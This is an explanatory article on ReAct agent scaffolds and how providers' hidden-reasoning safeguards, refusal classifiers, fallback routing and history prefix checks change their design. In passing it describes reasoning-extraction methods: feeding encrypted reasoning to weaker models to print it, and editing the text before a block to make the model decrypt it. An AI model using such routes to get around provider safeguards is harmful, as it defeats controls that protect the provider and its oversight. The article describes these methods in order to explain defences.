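# ReAct agents and hidden reasoning: how provider safeguards change the design of agent scaffolds

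## How a ReAct agent works and where its reasoning is kept

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over several steps and acts on something outside itself, such as a website, a code repository or a database. In most current agents, a large language model chooses the steps. The model itself only turns text into more text, so a developer wraps it in a program called a scaffold, or harness, which builds the prompts, runs the actions that the model requests and keeps the history. The model requests an action through a tool call, which gives the name of a tool, such as a search function, and its arguments in a form that the scaffold can execute. The trajectory is the full record of one run, including messages, tool calls, results and any visible reasoning.

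ReAct, from "reason" and "act", is a widely copied way of dividing work between a model and its scaffold. The model writes a thought in ordinary language, takes an action, reads the result and repeats until it can answer. The thoughts, actions and results all go into a single stream of text. Yao, Zhao and colleagues at Princeton and Google proposed the pattern in *ReAct* (October 2022). Until then, researchers had mostly studied reasoning and acting separately. Chain-of-thought prompting got a model to write out its reasoning before answering, but Yao and Cao (2022), in a blog post on the same work, also titled *ReAct*, pointed out that a model that only reasons has no contact with the outside world and little chance to update what it knows. Other systems chose actions without any reasoning in words.

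### The loop in symbols

Yao and colleagues start from the standard description of an agent. At time step t the agent receives an observation oₜ from a set O of possible observations and takes an action aₜ from a set A of possible actions. It picks the action by a policy π(aₜ | cₜ), which gives each possible action a probability in the light of the context cₜ. The context is everything that has happened so far:

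cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

For a language model, the context is the text in the prompt, and the policy is the model itself. The right action can depend on the context in a way that takes considerable reasoning to work out, and an agent that has to produce an action immediately cannot do that reasoning first. In one example from the paper, an agent in a text-based household game is looking for a pepper shaker. The context already shows that the shaker is not in the first sink basin, but the agent keeps issuing actions that make sense only if it is.

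ReAct's remedy is to enlarge the set of actions:

Â = A ∪ L

Here L is the space of language, meaning any string of text. An action âₜ from L is a thought. It does nothing to the environment, so no observation comes back. Its only effect is to lengthen the context:

cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, âₜ)

The model then chooses its next action from π(aₜ₊₁ | cₜ₊₁), where the context cₜ₊₁ now includes the thought. An ordinary action adds both itself and its result to the context, so cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, aₜ, oₜ₊₁).

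A thought influences an agent's later behaviour because it is text that the model will read again. If the scaffold drops the thought from the context, it can affect later steps only through the actions it has already shaped.

A thought can contain almost anything useful. In the paper's examples, thoughts break a goal into parts, supply common sense (a desk lamp is probably on a desk), pull the relevant fact out of a long observation, track progress or change a plan that has failed. For question answering, Yao and colleagues put a thought before every action. For long games, where an expert may need more than 50 moves, they let the model decide when to write a thought. Thoughts and moves in those games are numbered in a single sequence because the enlarged action set treats thoughts as actions.

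The main experiments involved no training. Because L is unlimited, an agent would struggle to learn from scratch which strings are useful thoughts, so the method relies on what a language model already knows about language. The researchers prompted PaLM-540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, with a few complete trajectories as examples. People wrote these by hand, recording their thoughts as well as their actions. As a control, the researchers removed only the thoughts from the same examples. The version with thoughts did better on all four benchmarks, by margins that differed a lot between tasks.

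### A worked example

The agent had three actions for answering factual questions. `search[entity]` returned the first five sentences of a Wikipedia page, or five similar titles if the page did not exist. `lookup[string]` returned the next sentence on that page that contained the string, like Ctrl+F in a browser. `finish[answer]` ended the task. Yao and colleagues deliberately made the search weak so that the model would have to reason its way to the right page.

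The ReAct paper's prompt for HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions draw on two or more Wikipedia passages, contains six hand-written examples. One asks whom Matt Groening named the *Simpsons* character Milhouse after, and includes an irrelevant clause about a musician who wrote a song about Milhouse. The example is written for the model to imitate, and a live run has the same form. The thoughts and observations are paraphrased here.

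| Step | Thought that the model writes | Action that the scaffold parses | Observation that the scaffold appends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The song does not matter; find Milhouse and see where his name comes from | `Search[Milhouse]` | He is a recurring character, voiced by Pamela Hayden, whom Groening created |
| 2 | Nothing here about the name; try looking for that phrase on the page | `Lookup[named after]` | The name comes from Richard Nixon's middle name, Milhous |
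| 3 | That settles it: Nixon | `Finish[Richard Nixon]` | None; the loop ends |

The scaffold mostly handles strings. *ReAct 论文注解*, bob798's Chinese-language annotation of the paper, describes a run. The prompt contains an instruction, the hand-written examples and the history of the current question, and it ends with the label "Thought 1:". The model writes the thought, then a line that begins "Action 1:". If nothing stopped it, it would go on to write "Observation 1:" and an invented search result. To prevent this, the scaffold sends the observation label along with the prompt as a stop sequence, a string at which the provider's server cuts off generation.

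The returned text ends with the action. The scaffold separates the action's name (`Search`) from its argument (`Milhouse`) and runs the search. It then appends the thought, the action and the real search result to the prompt, adds "Thought 2:" and sends the whole text back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model writes a `Finish` action or reaches a step limit, which is eight by default in bob798's account. Yao and colleagues allowed seven steps on HotpotQA because they found that more did not help.

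Each of the three steps in the table covers two time steps in the notation, one for the thought and one for the action. The question is o₁, and the first thought, â₁, gives c₂. The search, a₂, and its result, o₃, then give c₃. The final answer is a₆. By then the context holds the question, three thoughts, two earlier actions and two results, all in plain text in the scaffold's own memory.

A developer can therefore do anything with the reasoning text, including edit it. Yao and colleagues showed this with a run of the household game that had failed because one of the model's thoughts contained a false statement. When a person deleted that statement and added some hints to a later thought, the agent went on to succeed. This is a single example, and the researchers left systematic study for later, but the result follows from the mechanism, since editing a thought changes the text that the policy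 conditions on.

A ReAct agent takes little code to build. In *A simple Python implementation of the ReAct pattern for LLMs*, Simon Willison describes the pattern as teaching the model how to request an action, running the action and feeding the result back in. Developers also quickly added the pattern to software libraries. In *ReAct Prompting*, the paper's code repository, Yao and colleagues refer people with other tasks in mind to a ready-made ReAct agent in LangChain, a popular toolkit for building applications on language models.

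### From parsed text to structured tool calls

With the text format, the scaffold can act only if the model keeps to the agreed layout. A missing bracket or an extra remark on the action line may leave it with nothing it can run. In June 2023 OpenAI introduced a different arrangement for its API, the interface through which other programs send requests to its models, in *Function calling and other API updates* (2023). Willison describes it in *OpenAI*, a note on that announcement. The developer sends a description of each available function in JSON, a standard format for structured data. To call one, the model returns JSON containing the function's name and arguments. The developer's code runs the function and passes the result back. Willison called this "effectively an implementation of the ReAct pattern", which is right as far as actions and observations go.

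For the Milhouse question, the scaffold would now declare `search` and `lookup` as tools, each with one text argument. The model would return a structured call to `search`, and the scaffold would read the argument from a named field, so it wouldn't need a stop sequence or have to search the text for brackets. The scaffold could also drop `finish`, since a reply without a tool call can serve as the answer.

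Structured tool calling does not force the model to write a thought, as the 2022 format did. That format's prompt ended with "Thought 1:", so the model had to start with one. A structured response has one field for text and another for tool calls, and the text field can be empty. In *ReAct*, a developer's tutorial with recorded runs, Khan built the agent with a standard library function and asked for thoughts in the system prompt (the standing instructions at the head of a conversation). In the recorded run, Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, returned its tool calls with empty text. To fix this, Khan split each step into two requests. The first offers no tools, so the model can only write, and the second lets it act. One tutorial with one model cannot establish how common the problem is, but it does show that a scaffold can look like ReAct and run without a single written thought.

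### Reasoning in a channel of its own

In 2022, a model could reason in words only by writing a thought. That changed with reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before they answer, even if the prompt doesn't ask them to. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and other developers have released similar models. Their built-in reasoning is called native reasoning here, to distinguish it from the written thought that a ReAct prompt asks for. OpenAI's developer guide, *Reasoning models*, recommends such models for coding and multi-step agents, so they are now a normal choice for the work ReAct was designed to do.

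Anthropic's *Thinking*, the documentation for its Claude models, describes how a scaffold receives reasoning separately from the rest of the output. A response is a list of blocks, with one or more thinking blocks followed by ordinary text or a tool call. The model generates all the blocks in the same way, and Anthropic bills the reasoning as output even if the developer can't read it. Native reasoning is technically distinct mainly in how the model is trained to produce it and how the API packages it.

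A model that does this reasoning only at the start of its turn has to plan every tool call before seeing any results, which is close to the chain-of-thought weakness that ReAct was designed to fix. Interleaved thinking lets the model reason again after each result. According to Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, developers have to request this on Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and earlier Claude 4 models, through an experimental setting dated 14 May 2025. Newer models do it automatically with adaptive thinking, where the model decides on each request whether and how much to reason. On the most recent models, reasoning between tool calls always goes into thinking blocks.

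The ReAct loop has returned, this time inside the model's own output. Given the Milhouse question, such a model could reason in a thinking block, call `search`, receive the result, reason in another block, call `lookup` and then answer in plain text. The notation still fits, because the reasoning is an element of L, has no effect on the environment, and lengthens the context on which the next action depends. But the scaffold, which used to hold all of cₜ as text it could read and rewrite, may now hold part of it only as a sealed object that it has to pass from one request to the next.

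Written thoughts are still in use. *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026), a paper on models for industrial 3D printing, restates the 2022 notation with tool calls as the actions and thoughts that remain visible at every step. Using that format on a current model can produce two layers of reasoning. Developers cannot switch off native reasoning on Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, for example, so if a prompt also asks for a "Thought" line, the model may already have reasoned about the same step in a thinking block before writing it (and some models may refuse the request if it looks like an attempt to extract that reasoning). The written thought in such cases is probably closer to a report of the decision than to the reasoning that produced it, whereas in 2022 it was the model's only verbal deliberation.

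### Four places where reasoning can be

Native reasoning can reach a developer as plain text, as a summary or in encrypted form. Along with the written thought, these are four places to look for an agent's reasoning, and they differ in who has access and in what the model gets back. In the last column, "again" can mean on the next request within a task or after the user sends a new message. An agent makes many requests while it works on one task, and the model may see its earlier reasoning on the next request but lose it when a new user message arrives.

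| Where the reasoning is | Who can read it | Who can edit it | Does the model see it again? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written thought | Anyone who sees the model's output | The developer, through the scaffold | Yes, for as long as the scaffold keeps it in the history |
| Readable native reasoning | Whoever runs the model or receives its full output | Whoever runs the model | If the scaffold sends it back and the model's prompt format keeps it |
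| Reasoning summary | The developer, and anyone the developer shows it to | The developer can alter a copy, with no effect on the original reasoning | No |
| Encrypted reasoning block | The provider, whose server decrypts it for the model | Nobody outside the provider | Yes, on the next request of the same task, if the scaffold returns it; after a new user message, it depends on the model |

Readable native reasoning comes mainly from open-weight models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, which anyone can download and run. *How to use reasoning.encrypted_content with store=False (stateless)*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, reproduces the API specification's definition of a reasoning item, OpenAI's name for a reasoning block. The item has a field for clear text, which the thread marks as belonging to gpt-oss, and another for encrypted content. People who run an open model on their own machine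 also control the whole prompt, so in practice they can treat its native reasoning as they would a written thought.

On Claude models, the reasoning summary is written by a different model from the one that does the task. It is easy to mistake for the reasoning itself because it arrives in a field named "thinking" and is written in the first person. The model that does the task never receives the summary, and no setting returns the raw reasoning. Anthropic states that the summary preserves the key ideas, but outsiders cannot check this without the original. On many recent Claude models the summary is off by default, and the developer gets a thinking block with an empty text field.

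The same block also contains the full reasoning, encrypted in a field called the signature. When the scaffold returns the block with a tool result, Anthropic's server verifies that Claude produced it, decrypts the reasoning and puts it back into the prompt. The server ignores anything a developer has added to the empty text field, so developers can't steer the agent by editing its thoughts the way the researchers did in the household game. While a tool-using turn is in progress, the scaffold has to return these blocks complete and unmodified.

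OpenAI similarly lets developers request an encrypted version of the reasoning. OpenAI's *websocket events* explains that this carries the reasoning over between requests when OpenAI's servers do not store the conversation, for example because the customer has a zero-retention agreement. The specification in the forum thread tells developers who manage the history themselves to include the reasoning items in later requests. According to OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, the reason is that a model performs best and costs least when it has access to its earlier reasoning items.

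Some Claude models also write progress updates between tool calls, which don't fit neatly into the table. In a sentence or two, the agent tells the person watching what it has just found and what it will do next. Each update comes in its own thinking block, separate from the reasoning. The developer sees a summary of the update, while the model gets the full text back on the next request. When summaries are on, the developer cannot tell update blocks from reasoning blocks. A separate display setting, still in beta, shows the updates and keeps the reasoning hidden.

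How long a model keeps its native reasoning varies even among one company's models. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and later models in both lines keep the thinking blocks from all earlier turns in context by default. Claude Haiku 4.5 and the older models keep them only for the current turn. Haiku 4.5 does not support interleaved thinking, so an agent using it reasons only before its first tool call, and that reasoning stays in context while the agent searches and answers. When the user asks a follow-up question, Anthropic's API removes all earlier thinking blocks, and the model continues from the tool calls, their results and its visible answers. A written thought would remain in context because the API treats it as ordinary text.

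## Why prompts that ask for written thoughts are now refused

On several recent Claude models, a prompt that asks for a written thought can fail. A developer might ask for one to get readable reasoning from a model whose own reasoning is sealed, since an API treats a written thought as ordinary text. Anthropic runs classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) on these models, and one category is requests for the model's internal reasoning. When a classifier puts a request in that category, the API returns a refusal instead of the thought and the action.

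Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists six models whose classifiers can decline a request: Claude Fable 5, Fable 5.1, Opus 5, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. The oldest, Fable 5, was released on 9 June 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, so the reasoning-extraction refusal probably dates from then, although neither page dates the category. The list also does not show which refusal categories apply to each model. The evidence is firmer for Fable 5.1, because Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* states that its refusal categories match those of Fable 5. Claude Fable 5.2 is not on the list, so it is unclear whether a prompt that fails on Fable 5.1 would also fail on Fable 5.2.

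### Which parts of a ReAct prompt resemble the triggers

Anthropic defines the category as requests for the model to reproduce its internal reasoning in the response text, and gives four common examples. It does not mention ReAct, so the matches in this table are inferred from the wording of those examples.

| Documented trigger | Nearest part of a ReAct scaffold | How close the match is |
|---|---|---|
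| A thinking, reasoning or scratchpad section that the model fills in before it answers | The "Thought 1:" label, which the model completes before it writes an action | Very close, since the order and the purpose are the same |
| A reasoning, thinking or trace field in JSON output or in a tool input | A "thought" field beside the "action" field in a JSON step, or an extra argument on `search` for the model's reasoning | Very close |
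| Private notes, or a running log of the model's reasoning | The numbered thoughts that build up over a run | Partial, since the log also holds actions and results |
| Reasoning requested verbatim or in full | An instruction to show all reasoning at every step | Weak for the 2022 prompt, which taught short thoughts by example; strong where a developer has added such an instruction |

Fable 5 always reasons in a separate channel, so a written thought is in addition to that reasoning. When a prompt asks for a thought before each action, the model might write something new for the reader or repeat its private reasoning, and a classifier that looks only at the request can't distinguish the two cases. On Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, native reasoning is not always on, so a written thought could be the only reasoning, but Anthropic's list of triggers makes no exception for this.

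Not every ReAct prompt is likely to fail. Anthropic tells developers that they can still ask Claude to explain an answer briefly, give its evidence or sum up what it has done. In the Milhouse example, the second thought amounts to "nothing here about the name; try looking for that phrase on the page", which is about as long as a brief explanation and serves much the same purpose. Anthropic also writes that a refusal "usually" comes from prompts like the ones it lists, which doesn't imply that every scratchpad will trigger the classifier. The documentation suggests that a ReAct loop asking for one sentence of explanation is less likely to be refused than one demanding complete reasoning, but developers can only find out whether a particular prompt works by testing it on the API.

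Some scaffolds seem more likely than the original to trigger a refusal. Khan's repair for missing thoughts uses two requests, and the first offers no tools. On one of these Claude models, that first request would contain almost nothing but a demand for reasoning.

The developer may not have written the words that trigger the refusal. Anthropic warns that they can appear in a system prompt, a tool description or a skill (a packaged set of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task). A developer who uses a ready-made ReAct agent from a software library may never have read the prompt it sends, and connecting a third party's tool also brings in that tool's description.

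### What happens inside the loop

If a developer moves the Milhouse agent to Claude Fable 5.1 with as few changes as possible, parts of the old design fail with explicit errors. In a chat API, the nearest equivalent of ending the prompt with "Thought 1:" is prefill, where the developer writes the opening words of the model's reply. Fable 5.1 rejects prefill with status code 400, the standard web code for a faulty request. It returns the same code if the developer tries to switch off native reasoning or force a call to a particular tool. Forced calls were another way to make a model fill in a "thought" field, and Fable 5 still accepts them.

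A 400 error comes with a message and usually stops the program, so the developer notices and moves the request for thoughts into the system prompt. The next failure is much harder to see:

1. The scaffold sends its instructions, the tool descriptions and the question. The classifier assigns the request to the reasoning-extraction category.
2. Anthropic's server answers with status code 200, which means that the request succeeded. The response has its usual form, but the list of content blocks is empty and the `stop_reason` field holds the value `refusal`. A further field, `stop_details`, gives the category and a sentence of explanation, whose wording can change over time.
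3. A scaffold that does not check the stop reason hands the empty content to its parser. The parser looks for "Action 1:" or for a structured tool call, and finds neither.
4. The scaffold then does whatever its developer programmed it to do when there is no action.

A scaffold that parses text normally treats a missing action as a format error and asks the model to try again. The prompt still contains the request for thoughts, and Anthropic warns that sending a refused request to the same model usually leads to another refusal. The loop could therefore repeat until it reaches its step limit. A scaffold that uses structured tool calls can fail after a single request. If it treats any reply without a tool call as the final answer, the user receives an empty answer and the agent appears to have finished. Both outcomes are inferred from how the loops work, not taken from recorded incidents.

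A refusal can also come partway through the model's reply. The scaffold may already have received a thought, half an action or a complete line such as `Search[Milhouse]`. Anthropic tells developers to discard this partial output. A scaffold that ignores the stop reason might run the action anyway. That does little harm if the action is a Wikipedia search, but it could do serious harm if the action deletes files or sends messages.

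Ordinary monitoring will miss these refusals because operators usually watch for error codes and crashes, and a refusal produces neither. In a batch, where a developer submits many requests together for later processing, the API labels a refused item "succeeded". Anthropic advises logging each refusal as a separate event and detecting it from the stop reason, because the content may not be empty and the category may be null. Developers should also set retry limits per request rather than per session, since one turn can produce several refusals when an agent runs subagents (other agents it starts to handle parts of the task).

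### Fallback, and why this category has none by default

For some other refusals, Anthropic offers fallback, which sends the refused request to another model to answer. In the simplest option, still in beta, the developer adds one setting to the request, and Anthropic's server picks a model based on the refusal category. Developers can also name up to three models for the server to try in order, or retry from their own code. Only a classifier refusal triggers the server's fallback. If the chosen fallback model is overloaded, the developer gets the original refusal back.

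If a security agent on Fable 5.1 gets a cyber refusal on its third step and the developer has named Claude Opus 4.8 as the fallback, Opus 4.8 completes the step, and the response contains a marker at the point of the handover. For about an hour, the API stores the name of the model that answered, along with a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the text) of the conversation so far. When the scaffold sends the fourth step, the server matches the conversation to the stored hash and goes straight to Opus 4.8. This is called sticky routing, and it avoids an attempt on Fable 5.1 that would probably end in another refusal.

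The resulting trajectory comes from two models. The fourth step carries no handover marker, because no model declined it, so the scaffold has to check the response's model field and usage record to find out which model answered. Sticky routing is only best-effort, so Fable 5.1 may answer any later step. Opus 4.8 cannot read the reasoning blocks that Fable 5.1 produced. The API drops them, and Opus 4.8 works from the visible text, the tool calls and their results. Written thoughts would survive the handover because they are visible text, which is one practical advantage of the older format, although the models concerned may refuse to produce it.

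Anthropic recommends no fallback model for reasoning extraction. Under the default setting the refusal stands, and Anthropic tells developers to change the prompt instead of retrying. It doesn't explain why, but the reason is probably that the problem lies in the prompt. A developer whose prompt has a scratchpad can usually get an acceptable substitute from the same model by asking for a short explanation, whereas a defensive security researcher may need the content that a cyber classifier blocks, which a less capable model can often supply at lower risk. Security may also be a factor, because sending one model's reasoning to a weaker one is a known method of extracting it.

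The outcome is less certain for developers who name their own fallback models. Anthropic says this option applies whenever the requested model declines and mentions no exception for this category, and Opus 4.8 is not on the list of models with classifier refusals. A ReAct scaffold might therefore keep producing thoughts through an older model. Its developer would pay for both the refusal and the second attempt, and would no longer be running the model they chose.

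### Billing and false positives

Anthropic always charges for a refusal that arrives partway through a reply. When the refusal comes before any output, the charge depends on the category.

| Category | What the request might do | Anthropic warns that benign work can trigger it | Charge before any output |
|---|---|---|---|
| `cyber` | Enable cyber harm, such as malware | Yes | No |
| `bio` | Enable biological harm, such as dangerous laboratory methods | Yes | Yes |
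| `frontier_llm` | Help to develop competing AI models | Yes | Yes |
| `reasoning_extraction` | Get the model to reproduce its internal reasoning | No | Yes |
| `general_harms` | Fall under another part of the usage policy | Yes | No |

Anthropic says the charge is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. Someone who sends thousands of variations of a prompt to find one that works has to pay for each. As of September 2026, the company limits the charge to categories in which it measures "low volumes of false positives", and says the list may change as it continues measuring.

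A developer with an old prompt pays the same charge. Providers bill by the token, a small unit of text. If an agent's history has grown to 50,000 tokens, each refusal costs 50 cents at Fable 5.1's input price of $10 per million tokens, unless the scaffold uses the cheaper rate for cached text. Eight refused retries cost $4 and produce no answer. Every attempt also counts against the developer's rate limit, so repeated retries can slow down other agents on the same account.

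It is hard to judge from what Anthropic has published how often the classifier blocks prompts it should allow. Anthropic measured this itself and gives neither a figure nor a method. "Low volumes" may also mean a count rather than a rate, and a small number of mistakes could be a large share of a small category.

A bigger difficulty is that Anthropic does not explain whether it counts the refusal of a harmless request for written reasoning as a mistake. It warns that benign work can also set off the classifier in each of the four other categories, but gives no such warning for reasoning extraction. The definition of the category suggests why. It depends on what a request asks for, whereas the cyber category depends on what harm a request could enable. A harmless request flagged as cyber is therefore plainly an error, but a developer who adds a scratchpad to debug an agent has asked for exactly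 what the reasoning category covers, even with no bad intentions. If Anthropic counts that refusal as correct, its false-positive figure could be very low while many honest developers get refusals.

The main worry behind these safeguards is the unauthorised training of one model on another's outputs. In its issue brief *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, which represents large AI developers, calls it particularly challenging to address this without discouraging legitimate use, because distillation has both legitimate and illegitimate uses. Developers who think Anthropic has misjudged their request can reword the prompt and, if that fails, send the request's ID to Anthropic's support staff.

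### OpenAI's classifiers, and what is known about Google

OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November 2026, according to the Spanish news report *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* in OKDIARIO. Three days later, OpenAI published *Combatting adversarial distillation*, which describes a combination of adversarial testing, model training, classifiers and API protections, supported by investigations of coordinated extraction.

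According to ITHome's Chinese news report *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展* (2026), OpenAI trained the models on simulated attacks so that they would recognise and refuse requests for their chain of thought. It also put classifiers on the input and output to detect attacks and leaked reasoning. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*, a wire story from the Indian agency ANI, also mentions both sets of classifiers.

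A request for written thoughts could therefore fail at several points. If the model declines, the scaffold probably receives a polite refusal with no action, which a loop built on structured tool calls would treat as the final answer. If an output classifier intervenes, the model may already have written its reply. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* describes an earlier version of this defence. After an extraction campaign in July 2026, OpenAI added checks to detect and hold back streamed output that might expose reasoning.

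For ReAct agents, the most important question is whether OpenAI also inspects tool calls, since many structured scaffolds keep the thought in a tool argument. In his account of OpenAI's post, *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, O'Shei (2026) says that output classifiers scan the arguments of each tool call for leaked reasoning before the caller receives them. If he is right, a thought moved from the reply into a tool argument would still be checked, which would match Anthropic's rule about reasoning fields in tool inputs. But for now the claim rests on one secondhand report, a short note on a personal blog. OpenAI's own introduction to its safeguards refers only to "classifiers", and neither ITHome nor ANI mentions tool arguments. The claim is plausible because OpenAI had said after the July campaign that it needed further checks against attacks through tool outputs,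 though a tool's output differs from the arguments that a model sends to it.

The two companies also seem to look for somewhat different things. Anthropic's category covers what a prompt asks for, so a request for a scratchpad can trigger it before the model writes anything. OpenAI's output classifiers check for leaked reasoning. If the model writes a brief "Thought" line for the reader without repeating its private reasoning, that line might pass an output check on GPT-6.2 Astra and still fall within Anthropic's definition. This is a guess based on short descriptions, and OpenAI's input classifiers could well stop the same prompt earlier.

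Developers who use OpenAI's models have less information for diagnosing failures. Anthropic gives developers a list of typical wordings, a stop reason to test for and a category to log. The accounts by ITHome, ANI and O'Shei contain nothing comparable for GPT-6.2, and they do not describe what a scaffold receives when a classifier fires. All three report OpenAI's own figures for how few attacks now succeed, but none gives a figure for harmless requests blocked by mistake, which could be common even if few attacks succeed. Staying on an older model may not avoid the problem, since OKDIARIO reports that OpenAI is also applying some of the improvements to GPT-6 Astra. An agent that has run for months could therefore begin to fail even though its developer has changed neither the prompt nor the model.

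The evidence for Google is indirect. Tom's Hardware describes an experiment from early July 2026 in which researchers took encrypted reasoning from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models and gave it to weaker models from the same companies, which wrote it out in plain text. After the companies acknowledged the researchers' report, the same attacks no longer worked. Google has evidently closed that route, but doing so only requires limiting which models can read which reasoning blocks, so developers can't infer from the fix whether a Gemini model would refuse a prompt that asks for a thought before each action.

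## Why editing an agent's history breaks hidden reasoning

A developer who removes every instruction to write out thoughts can still lose an agent's reasoning if the scaffold edits the conversation history. Scaffolds often do this between API requests to refresh the date in the system prompt, delete old reminders or shorten a long history. On several recent Claude models, such an edit makes the reasoning blocks that come after it unusable, and by default the API rejects the whole request.

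### Why the client holds reasoning it cannot read

A language model retains nothing between requests, so each request has to contain all the context for the response. Programmers call an API that works this way stateless. According to Anthropic, its coding agent, Claude Code, therefore resends the full context with every new message, including the system prompt and all earlier messages and tool results.

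Reasoning therefore has to pass through the client too, so providers encrypt it when they don't want the client to read it. In its 2025 documentation, Anthropic gave its stateless API as one reason for signing each block. At that time, the signature served to prove that Claude had generated the block.

A client could still return a genuine block after changing the conversation around it. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a user could expose the hidden reasoning by editing the text before a block to make Claude decrypt the block and print it. Anthropic now prevents this with rules it calls preserved thinking.

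Encryption had already stopped developers from editing the reasoning itself. Under the new rules, they also can't edit anything that came before the reasoning if they want the model to see that reasoning again. Even correcting a wrong search result near the start of a run makes the agent lose all the reasoning that followed.

### What the prefix check compares

When a scaffold returns a reasoning block, the API runs a prefix check, which tests whether the system prompt, the set of tools and every earlier message are the same as when the model produced the block. Anthropic tells developers to keep them identical to the byte, so changing one digit in a timestamp counts as an edit. Adding new messages at the end is always fine, and developers call a history that changes only by such additions append-only.

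The check ignores settings outside those three parts, such as the maximum reply length, and the markers that control caching. If the scaffold supplies an image or document as a web link, the API compares the downloaded file, not the address. A temporary link can therefore change every hour without invalidating any reasoning, as long as it leads to the same file, but a link to "the latest screenshot" invalidates later reasoning as soon as the picture changes.

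When a block fails, the API by default returns a 400 error that identifies the first failing block. The message usually ends with a sentence about what changed, according to Anthropic's *Troubleshooting thinking*. Resending the same request does not help. Developers can instead choose `drop_block`, which removes the failing block and every reasoning block after it, and the model continues without them. Anthropic doesn't charge for dropped blocks, but the model may have to redo the reasoning, which can use many more output tokens. The company recommends dropping blocks only as a stopgap. The setting applies to only one request, so a scaffold that uses it to rescue a session has to include it in every later request.

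Returning an error by default makes sense during testing because an error is easier to notice than missing reasoning. In batches, however, the API drops failing blocks unless the developer asks for errors, so a batch evaluation could lose reasoning in many conversations without any item failing.

### Which models and accounts it covers

On Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, the check applies to every API account. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it applies only to accounts created on or after 31 August 2026. Anthropic started with new accounts because it sees the most distillation-related abuse from them. The same rule applies to customers who use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Claude Code and Claude.ai handle the blocks themselves, so their users don't need to change anything.

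Two developers running identical code on Opus 5.5 can get different results because one opened an account earlier. A developer with an older account can test whether a scaffold would pass by setting the mismatch option, which turns the check on for that request.

Anthropic's documents are inconsistent about Claude Mythos 5.1. In September 2026, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5.1 did not run the check. By November, Anthropic was listing it among the models with preserved thinking, but its table of covered models and accounts does not include Mythos 5.1. Treating the model as covered is safest.

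OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many model providers, tells its customers that enforcement on Fable 5.1 depends on which provider serves the request, so the same edit may succeed one day and fail the next with no change to the code. When an edit fails, OpenRouter passes the error on, and it drops blocks only if the developer asks it to.

### A clock in the system prompt

Suppose the Milhouse agent runs on Fable 5.2 and its system prompt includes the line "The time is 09:00". The agent reasons (r₁) and calls `search`, reasons again (r₂) and calls `lookup`, then reasons once more (r₃) and answers "Richard Nixon". At 09:05 the user asks a follow-up question. The scaffold rebuilds the system prompt with the new time and sends it with the full history.

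| Reasoning block | What has to be unchanged | If the scaffold edits the clock | If the scaffold appends the new time |
|---|---|---|---|
| r₁, before the search | System prompt, tools, question | Fails | Valid |
| r₂, before the lookup | All of that, plus the search and its result | Fails | Valid |
| r₃, before the answer | All of that, plus the lookup and its result | Fails | Valid |

All three blocks fail because the system prompt comes before them. By default the developer gets a 400 error that names r₁. With `drop_block`, the model answers the follow-up from the visible conversation alone: the question, the tool calls, their results and its own short answer.

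In the append-only version, the scaffold leaves "09:00" where it is. After the follow-up question, it adds a new `system` message saying that the time is now 09:05. The model gives this message the same authority as the system prompt. Every block is still valid because nothing before r₃ has changed.

A scaffold that updates the clock on every request would fail much earlier. In its second request, which returns the first search result, r₁ would already follow a changed prompt, so the agent would never get past its first tool call. The position of an edit also matters. If the scaffold had shortened the search result instead of changing the clock, r₂ and r₃ would fail but r₁ would not.

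### Removing the oldest reasoning and removing the middle

Reasoning blocks do not count as part of the prefix, but each one contains a record of the reasoning block before it. Once the Milhouse agent has answered, the scaffold can delete r₁ alone, or r₁ and r₂ together, and keep the later blocks. If it deletes only r₂, r₃ fails, because r₃ has a record of r₂ and the nearest earlier block is now r₁.

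Anthropic does not explain why it allows a gap at the start. The likely reason is that old reasoning takes up space and developers commonly clear the oldest first. Developers can clear reasoning only from finished turns, because the scaffold has to return every block while a tool call is waiting for its result.

### Scaffold habits that fail

Most of the habits that trigger the check were harmless before it existed. Anthropic provides a substitute for each, though several of the substitutes are still in beta.

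| Habit | Why later reasoning fails | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding the system prompt with the time, budget or mode | The system prompt comes before every block | Fix the prompt at the start and append a system message when something changes |
| Adding a reminder for one step and deleting it on the next | The deletion changes an earlier part of the history | Leave the reminder in place and mark it to expire (beta) |
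| Adding or removing tools during a session | The tool list comes before every block | Declare the tools at the start and switch them on or off with later messages (beta) |
| Linking to a file whose contents change | The downloaded file is different | Upload a fixed copy |
| Summarising old turns but keeping recent ones with their reasoning | The recent reasoning came after turns that no longer exist | Summarise the whole history, or have the server write the summary (beta) |

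Reminders are the most common case, according to Anthropic. A scaffold might add "request independent reads together" after each tool result, then remove the line on the next request so that copies don't pile up. With the replacement, the scaffold keeps every copy in the history it sends. Once a reminder expires, the API stops showing it to the model and stops charging for it. A tool result makes the reminder expire, so it still lasts for one step. Developers who don't want to use the beta feature can leave the old copies in, and the model will act on the newest.

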